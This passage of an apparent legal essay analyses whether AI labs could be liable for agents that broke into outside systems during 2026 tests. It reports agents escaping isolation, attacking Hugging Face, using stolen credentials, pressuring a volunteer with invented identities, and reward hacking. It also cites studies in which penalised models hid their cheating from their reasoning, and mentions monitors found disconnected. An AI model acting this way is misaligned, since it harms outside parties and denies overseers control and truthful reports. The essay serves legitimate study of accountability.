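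One of their examples comes from copyright. A judge would ask whether the AI company had made enough effort to reduce the risk of copying, rather than rule on each output that resembles a protected work. If it had, the company would have a defence. Under a similar hacking law, a court would ask how well a company had isolated its test machines and watched its agents, and would not need to decide whether the agents intended the access.

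The proposal holds even if agents have intentions of some kind, because a court still has to decide what to demand of the humans. The premise that agents have none may be out of date, since the agents of 2026 planned, cooperated and argued about whether to go ahead.

The difficulty is greater in criminal law, because the US Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of the crime. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a trial judge told a jury that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences" of voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the homicide conviction because jurors might have thought that they had to find intent or that the defendant had to disprove it. In England, by contrast, the House of Lords held in 1960 that a driver who killed a policeman clinging to his car could be guilty of murder on the basis of what a reasonable person would have foreseen.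 Parliament reversed that rule in 1967.

An American jury can still infer that a company intended an intrusion if the evidence shows that someone intended it, but the jury may not substitute foreseeability for that evidence. Objective standards therefore suit a negligence claim, or a new offence of careless deployment, much better than they suit a prosecution under the existing CFAA.

### The agent's design as evidence about people

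*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a third approach, in which courts would use an AI agent's apparent aims only as a clue to the human choices that shaped its behaviour. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. None of the agents can be a defendant, the user's request was innocent, and the developer can say that the product has many lawful uses.

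Under this approach, a court would use the strength of the system's goal-seeking as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then draw a causal diagram linking the developer, any company that had modified the model, the operator and the user, and divide the blame among them.

Safety features are probably the most useful of these for the 2026 incidents. Someone at OpenAI decided to run the hacking tests without the classifiers it uses on public products, and a court can ask who that was and what they knew. The agents' persistence also came from a human decision about training.

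The inference from an agent's goals to human intent is much weaker. Mukherjee and Chang reason that developers train these models with rewards modelled on human decisions, so the models' behaviour can reveal human choices. But training often produces behaviour that nobody wanted. If a shop pays its staff a bonus for every sale, they may lie to customers. The lies are evidence of a bad bonus scheme, and perhaps of a careless owner, but they do not prove that the owner wanted customers deceived. OpenAI's agents may likewise have learned to break rules because their training rewarded correct answers.

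A prosecutor could still use the approach to decide which training records to demand, but proof of intent would have to come from the records themselves. Mukherjee and Chang's case studies concern car accidents, discrimination, policing and price-fixing, and none is a prosecution for hacking.

### What an agent's written reasoning can prove

The most striking evidence from 2026 is the text that agents wrote as they worked, such as the note at OpenAI that using a credential was "arguably unauthorized". American courts could probably admit this text, because the hearsay rule, which excludes many out-of-court statements, applies only to statements by people. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker that Google Earth had automatically labelled with coordinates was not hearsay, because a program had made the assertion. A party using an agent's transcript would still have to show that it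 was genuine, which would usually require the AI company's records.

A transcript can show what information the agent had and in what order it acted. It can also rule out some innocent explanations, such as a typing error, if the agent discussed whether it could use a stranger's password and then used it. Transcripts can also help the company. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation before it published its malicious package, which somewhat supports Anthropic's view that false information about the test contributed to the incident.

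But the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the agent. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answers. When a model had evidently used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. One type of hint told the model that it had obtained the answer through unauthorized access to a system. For that type, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more or less.

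Given these results, an agent's failure to mention authorization in a transcript is poor evidence that it didn't process the warning signs. An explicit doubt is stronger evidence that it did, though the doubt may have had little effect on what the agent did next.

Training can make the problem worse. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A company could therefore remove evidence of cheating from a model's transcripts without improving its behaviour. Anyone relying on transcripts in court would need to know whether the company had rewarded or penalised the model for its written reasoning during training.

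When many agents act together, it is also unclear whose reasoning should count. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused because its instructions did not cover the target, and another told the group to go ahead. A prosecutor would quote the agent that said to go ahead, and a defence lawyer would quote the one that paused.

The transcripts record what agents wrote, but the accused would be a company or its staff. An agent's doubts about permission are evidence of a person's knowledge only if that person read them, or perhaps deliberately avoided reading them. Nobody at Anthropic could have read all of its test runs as they happened. The most valuable record for a prosecutor might be the one showing which employees opened which transcripts, and when.

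## When a foreseeable kind of intrusion counts as known or reckless

A company that runs enough tests may be almost sure, before anyone reads a transcript, that one of its agents has broken into a computer. It may not know which agent did it, when, or whose computer it was. Lawyers disagree about whether that expectation amounts to a guilty mind, and part of the disagreement is about whether to assess the risk for each test or for all the tests together.

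### Ten runs and 50,000 runs

Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting into somebody else's system on each run, independently of its other runs. The figure is invented, but the method works for any figure. Each run has a 0.9999 chance of passing without an intrusion, so the chance that all of them do is 0.9999 raised to the power of the number of runs. The chance of at least one intrusion is 1 minus that result.

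A user who runs the agent ten times has about a 0.1% chance of at least one intrusion. A laboratory that runs it 50,000 times has about a 99.3% chance, and should expect five intrusions on average. Yet the user and the laboratory's engineers would both be right to say that the next run will almost certainly not involve an intrusion.

The *Model Penal Code*'s test for knowing that a result will follow is whether it is "practically certain". The Code sets no percentage for this, but a jury could reasonably accept a 99.3% chance of at least one intrusion. The laboratory therefore seems to know that the series of runs will produce an intrusion, but is far from knowing that any single run will.

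Independence is the weakest assumption here, because agents can copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

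When agents copy one another, the chance of any intrusion can fall even if the expected number stays the same. Suppose the 50,000 agents work in groups of 100, and either everyone in a group breaks in or nobody does. If each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking in, the expected number of intrusions is still five, but the chance of any at all falls to about 5%. A laboratory whose agents share notes may therefore be less certain that an intrusion will happen, but have more reason to worry because intrusions would come 100 at a time.

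### Why cheating rates are not intrusion rates

The closest figure to a real intrusion rate comes from Anthropic's review of its own tests, in which 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, reached a real organization. At that rate, 50,000 independent runs would have an 88% chance of producing at least one intrusion. But four of the six runs hit the same company, and counting the three separate incidents instead lowers the chance to about 65%, well short of practical certainty.

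AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a very different rate under other conditions. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs. Nine of the 10 involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI had run only 43 times. One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The most serious attempts failed, so this is a rate of attempts rather than successful intrusions. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

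Rates of cheating are much easier to find. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

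A prosecutor could not multiply the 0.8% cheating rate by 50,000 and tell a jury that OpenAI should have expected 400 break-ins, because the rate includes cheating that isn't a break-in. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, undermines the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In Faisal's example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That isn't an intrusion into a stranger's computer, which would also require internet access and a vulnerable target. For a cheating rate of 0.8% to produce the assumed intrusion rate of 1 in 10,000, one cheat in 80 would have to be a break-in, and the tracker does not measure that share.

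Even the number of cheats found depends on who looks for them and how. NIST, the US government's standards agency, warns that its figures show only what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the main reason to take such figures seriously, which is that small cheats may be a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. That is plausible, but it would make cheating a warning sign of worse behaviour, not a measure of it.

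A single model can also look safe or dangerous depending on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company planted decoy targets in the hardest ExploitGym problems, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. In simulated versions of employees' coding tasks, Astra still misbehaved seriously on occasion, for instance by taking a service's secret token and using it to read messages. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite ranking in simulated hard hacking tests, where Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than Sol.

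| Measured by | What counted | Rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Runs that got into a real organization | 6 of 141,006 (0.004%) | Models told they had no internet access |
| AISI | Runs with unsanctioned action against real targets | 10 of 122 (8.2%) | Internet access on, filters off |
| AISI, reported by OpenAI | Attacks by GPT-6 Astra outside the test's scope | 60 of 499 (12%) | Simulated; instructions did not mention the internet |
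| OpenAI | Serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra | 34 of 54,218 (0.06%) | Simulated coding tasks from OpenAI's staff |
| Gray Swan | Cheating by GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Average of 25 scenarios |

The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra improved most in tests resembling the Hugging Face attack, but only two- or threefold in realistic work. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero against its decoys does not show how the model would behave in the real world.

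These rates matter to a court mainly as evidence of what people at a company believed when they started a test, so a figure that Gray Swan published in December cannot show what anyone at OpenAI knew in July.

### The builder who expects a death

Even if a laboratory had a reliable estimate and was 99.3% sure that an intrusion would happen, many lawyers would deny that it knew of the intrusion that followed. *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), by the American law professor Kenneth Simons, is the fullest discussion of this problem. Simons distinguishes *individualized* knowledge that an act will harm a particular victim from *statistical* knowledge that a large activity will very probably harm somebody.

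Simons describes the owner of a big construction project who takes every reasonable precaution but correctly predicts that some workers will die. Hardly anyone would call this owner a murderer, but an owner who drops a girder on a worker standing below, rather than lose time waiting, is a murderer.

How the risk builds up matters more here than the second owner's ability to name the victim. Someone who leaves a bomb in a crowded station doesn't know who will die either, but is clearly a murderer. The bomber's single act is very likely to kill, whereas the builder makes thousands of reasonable decisions, each very unlikely to kill anyone, and a death is nearly certain only when they are taken together.

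If courts added up such decisions, a laboratory's guilt would depend on its size. A single laboratory that ran 50,000 tests would be practically certain of an intrusion. If ten laboratories ran 5,000 each, the public would face the same danger, but each laboratory would have only about a 39% chance of an intrusion, so none would be practically certain of one. A company could avoid "knowledge" by splitting itself into subsidiaries.

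The American Law Institute took a similar view in its summary of tort law, under which a person intends harm if they are substantially certain it will follow. Its commentary recommends limiting this rule to harm to a particular victim or to "a small class of potential victims within a localized area", which would not cover everyone with a computer on the internet.

These are good reasons not to treat the laboratory as a knowing intruder, but the comparison with the builder is somewhat too favorable to it. Construction workers know that the job is dangerous and are paid for it, while the owners of the hacked servers had not agreed to any risk. The builder in the example also took every reasonable precaution. If a laboratory has not taken such precautions, the natural charge is recklessness.

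The class of foreseeable victims can also shrink. Agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find test answers there. A company that repeated the test today, with the same access to the internet, could make a fairly good guess about who the victim would be.

The dispute matters more in Australia than in the United States. Australia's wider definition of intention might cover statistical knowledge, but under the CFAA a prosecutor who proved knowledge would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

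### Testing for recklessness

Recklessness doesn't require certainty, so the counting problem is less serious, but somebody must have been aware of the risk. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI in August that it had been "on notice of the risks". They cited an agent that left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and tests in which staff had found monitoring systems disconnected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that, in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and that some earned rewards for it.

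OpenAI found the evidence about rewards in its later investigation, so that evidence doesn't prove that anyone had noticed at the time. The California Attorney General's allegation that the company "ignored or missed" warning signs covers two different mental states. Ignoring a sign is reckless if the risk was bad enough, while missing one is at most negligent. California doesn't have to choose between them in its civil suit, but a prosecutor who had to prove recklessness would need to show that the company ignored the signs.

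The risk must also be substantial, but the harm need not be likely. In 1997 Nathan Hall, a ski-lift operator, skied down a slope in Vail very fast and out of control, hit another skier and killed him. Two Colorado courts threw out the charge of reckless manslaughter because a fatal collision was less likely than not. The state's supreme court reinstated it in *People v. Hall* (2000), holding that a small chance of harm can be a substantial risk if the harm is grave enough. A jury later convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser crime.

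A defence lawyer for an AI laboratory would emphasise the 1 in 10,000 chance on each run, and add that most intrusions only expose files. The prosecutor would answthat the laboratory decides once, for the whole series, how to isolate its machines, so it risked five intrusions. That answer is more convincing here than in the argument about knowledge, because the prosecutor wants to blame the company for that single decision.

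The next question is whether the risk was justified. Testing a model without its safety filters helps defenders as well as the developer, but that benefit justifies only the risks the test requires. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's test and its response to the attack "reckless" in a letter to the company's chief executive. Whether OpenAI was reckless in the legal sense depends largely on which precautions it could have taken without spoiling the test.

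Some precautions take very little effort. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet. When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A laboratory that knew of this result and still left out such an instruction would struggle to explain why. However, 2 in 500 is 40 times the rate assumed in the example, so an instruction is no substitute for disconnecting the machine.

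Failed precautions are harder to judge. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's agents got out again, unnoticed, two days after staff cleaned up the compromised system. If the staff honestly believed their repair had worked, they were not consciously disregarding the risk, although they may have been negligent in not checking it. If someone with the power to stop the tests doubted the repair and resumed them anyway, that person was probably reckless.

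AISI describes a state of mind somewhere between the two. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough. Its staff had evidently thought about the danger, but they may have consciously accepted only a lesser risk, because they did not anticipate that agents would use the connection against real people.

### Choosing not to look

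A Supreme Court case about deep fryers is the leading American decision on whether a company can avoid liability by learning as little as possible. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB, copied everything except its appearance and sold the copies to American retailers. It had hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that its design was a copy. SEB held an American patent and sued.

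In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that SEB had to prove that the defendant knew of the infringement, and that wilful blindness would be enough. A defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected a looser test of deliberate indifference to a known risk, to keep wilful blindness distinct from recklessness. The case was civil, but the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law.

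A laboratory manager who accepts the 1 in 10,000 figure and knows that 50,000 runs have taken place must think it highly probable that some agent got into a stranger's system. That belief could satisfy the first condition, even though it rests on arithmetic alone. A defence lawyer would reply that the relevant fact is the particular intrusion in the indictment, about which the manager had no belief.

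The second condition is usually harder to meet. Ordering staff to delete transcripts unread would meet it, as would switching off an alert for fear of what it might report. Timing matters too, because a manager who starts avoiding the truth in August does not thereby know what happened in July.

It is getting harder for a company to argue that it could not have monitored its AI agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI used an automated system to monitor tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. The system raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has extended such monitoring to every run in which Astra uses tools, including training and evaluation, and the system pages staff who can stop the work. Turning off such a monitor would be a deliberate step. A company that never installed one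 could be accused of negligence, or of recklessness if someone had recognised the danger.

### What the first incidents told everyone else

Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company could plead ignorance, and that any repeat is knowing. His argument depends on what everyone has learned from earlier incidents about the agents' capabilities, not on a laboratory's calculations. He accepted in his interview with Johnson that applying the CFAA to such cases could be complicated.

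Commentators disagreed at first about how much the early incidents had established. When Anthropic announced its three incidents, Willison (2026) wrote that this was "turning into something of a pattern". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures did not establish a pattern across the industry, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

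AISI's experience shows the weakness in Kajunju's argument. Its agents targeted real people between 25 and 28 July, just after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so by his reasoning AISI could no longer claim ignorance. But its staff did not know what these agents were doing until a security alert on the morning of 28 July, and they then stopped every run within an hour. Under the US Justice Department's charging policy, prosecutors look for awareness of the access itself, which the staff lacked until the alert even though they had notice of what agents can do.

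That reply is right about knowledge, but notice still matters for negligence and recklessness. A company can no longer say that an escape was unforeseeable, which helps a plaintiff prove negligence. Notice also makes it easier to infer that someone was conscious of the risk, which is the first step towards recklessness. The inference is stronger when the warning was closer. An incident in the company's own tests is better evidence than one at another company, and an earlier escape from the same set of machines is stronger still.

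Reports from ordinary users can add to a developer's general notice of the risk. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents collected from public posts, 237 of which an AI classifier labelled as unauthorized access. The complaints are unverified, and nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they don't show how often agents gain unauthorized access. But they make it harder for a developer to claim that the problem was obscure.

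California's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable relies on this general kind of foresight, since the state also says in its complaint that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". The two statements are consistent because a company can be sure that its models will do something unexpected without knowing what it will be.

### Dogs and tigers

Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was, because everyone knows that tigers are dangerous. The keeper of a dog is liable without negligence only if they knew that this particular dog had a vicious tendency. Lawyers sometimes say that a dog gets "one free bite", but a habit of lunging at people may be enough to show that the keeper knew, even if the dog had never bitten anyone.

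Kajunju treats AI agents like tigers, in that an intrusion by one puts every owner on notice. A defence lawyer would rather treat them like dogs and ask what this particular model had done before. Gray Swan's results give the defence some support, because they varied between models from 0.8% to 62.8%. But laboratories replace their models every few months, so if notice required an earlier intrusion by the same model, the companies would rarely have it.

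Those are rules about compensation. In criminal law, the best comparison is the case of Marjorie Knoller, a lawyer in San Francisco. In January 2001, one of the two large dogs she kept with her husband attacked and killed their neighbour Diane Whipple in the hallway of their apartment building. Witnesses described about 30 earlier occasions when the dogs had threatened people or other animals. A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder.

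In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that convicting Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dog killed a neighbor required proof that she knew she was endangering human life. Awareness that the dog might seriously injure someone was not enough. The court sent the case back, and a trial judge reinstated the murder conviction the following year.

Knoller did not know that the dog would attack anyone that day. General awareness of a danger can therefore support even a murder conviction if the crime punishes conscious disregard of that danger. The CFAA's information offence does not punish conscious disregard, so the comparison is a better argument for a new crime of recklessness than for a charge under the present law.

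The case also shows that the awareness must be of the kind of harm that occurred. A laboratory that knew its agents cheated on tests was not necessarily aware that they would break into strangers' computers. An earlier break-in by its agents would be much better evidence of that awareness.

Legislatures can drop the requirement that a defendant was aware of the risk. Under Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, an owner whose dog is dangerously out of control can be guilty even if they had no reason to think it dangerous. Krook proposes similar strict liability for people who use AI agents, where the risks are common knowledge. This would be harsh on the user with ten runs, who faces a 0.1% chance of an intrusion and cannot inspect the model, but more suitable for the laboratory.

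### From accident to knowledge

Suppose a laboratory's agent escapes from a test and copies the guest list from a hotel's server. The intrusion is an accident if the staff isolated the test machines, checked the isolation and watched the runs, and the agent got out through a flaw that no expert knew of. This is true even if the staff accepted beforehand that no isolation is perfect.

If nobody had checked whether the machines could reach the internet, the laboratory was probably negligent, though the *Model Penal Code* counts only a gross lapse as negligence. On what is known so far, Anthropic's incidents are closest to negligence. Anthropic has agreed to let METR read the transcripts and question its employees, who may share confidential information. This assessment could change if the interviews showed that somebody had suspected the connection was live.

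The laboratory was reckless if someone with the power to stop the test had seen signs that agents were getting out, doubted that the repair had worked, and carried on to meet a deadline. The most damaging evidence would probably be an engineer's message raising the doubt and the manager's reply.

Knowledge requires something more specific. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. There is no sign that anyone noticed at the time. But suppose an engineer had seen the agent reach that company whenever it ran the task, and had then scheduled the task again unchanged. The comparison with the builder would no longer help, because the next intrusion would have been close to certain and the engineer would have known which company it would affect.

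An engineer might also watch live as the agent logs in to the hotel's server, and let it continue. From then on, the engineer knows about the access and knows that the hotel has not allowed it. A prosecutor could even argue that the access had become intentional, because an engineer who leaves the agent running is like someone who stumbles into a system and decides to stay.
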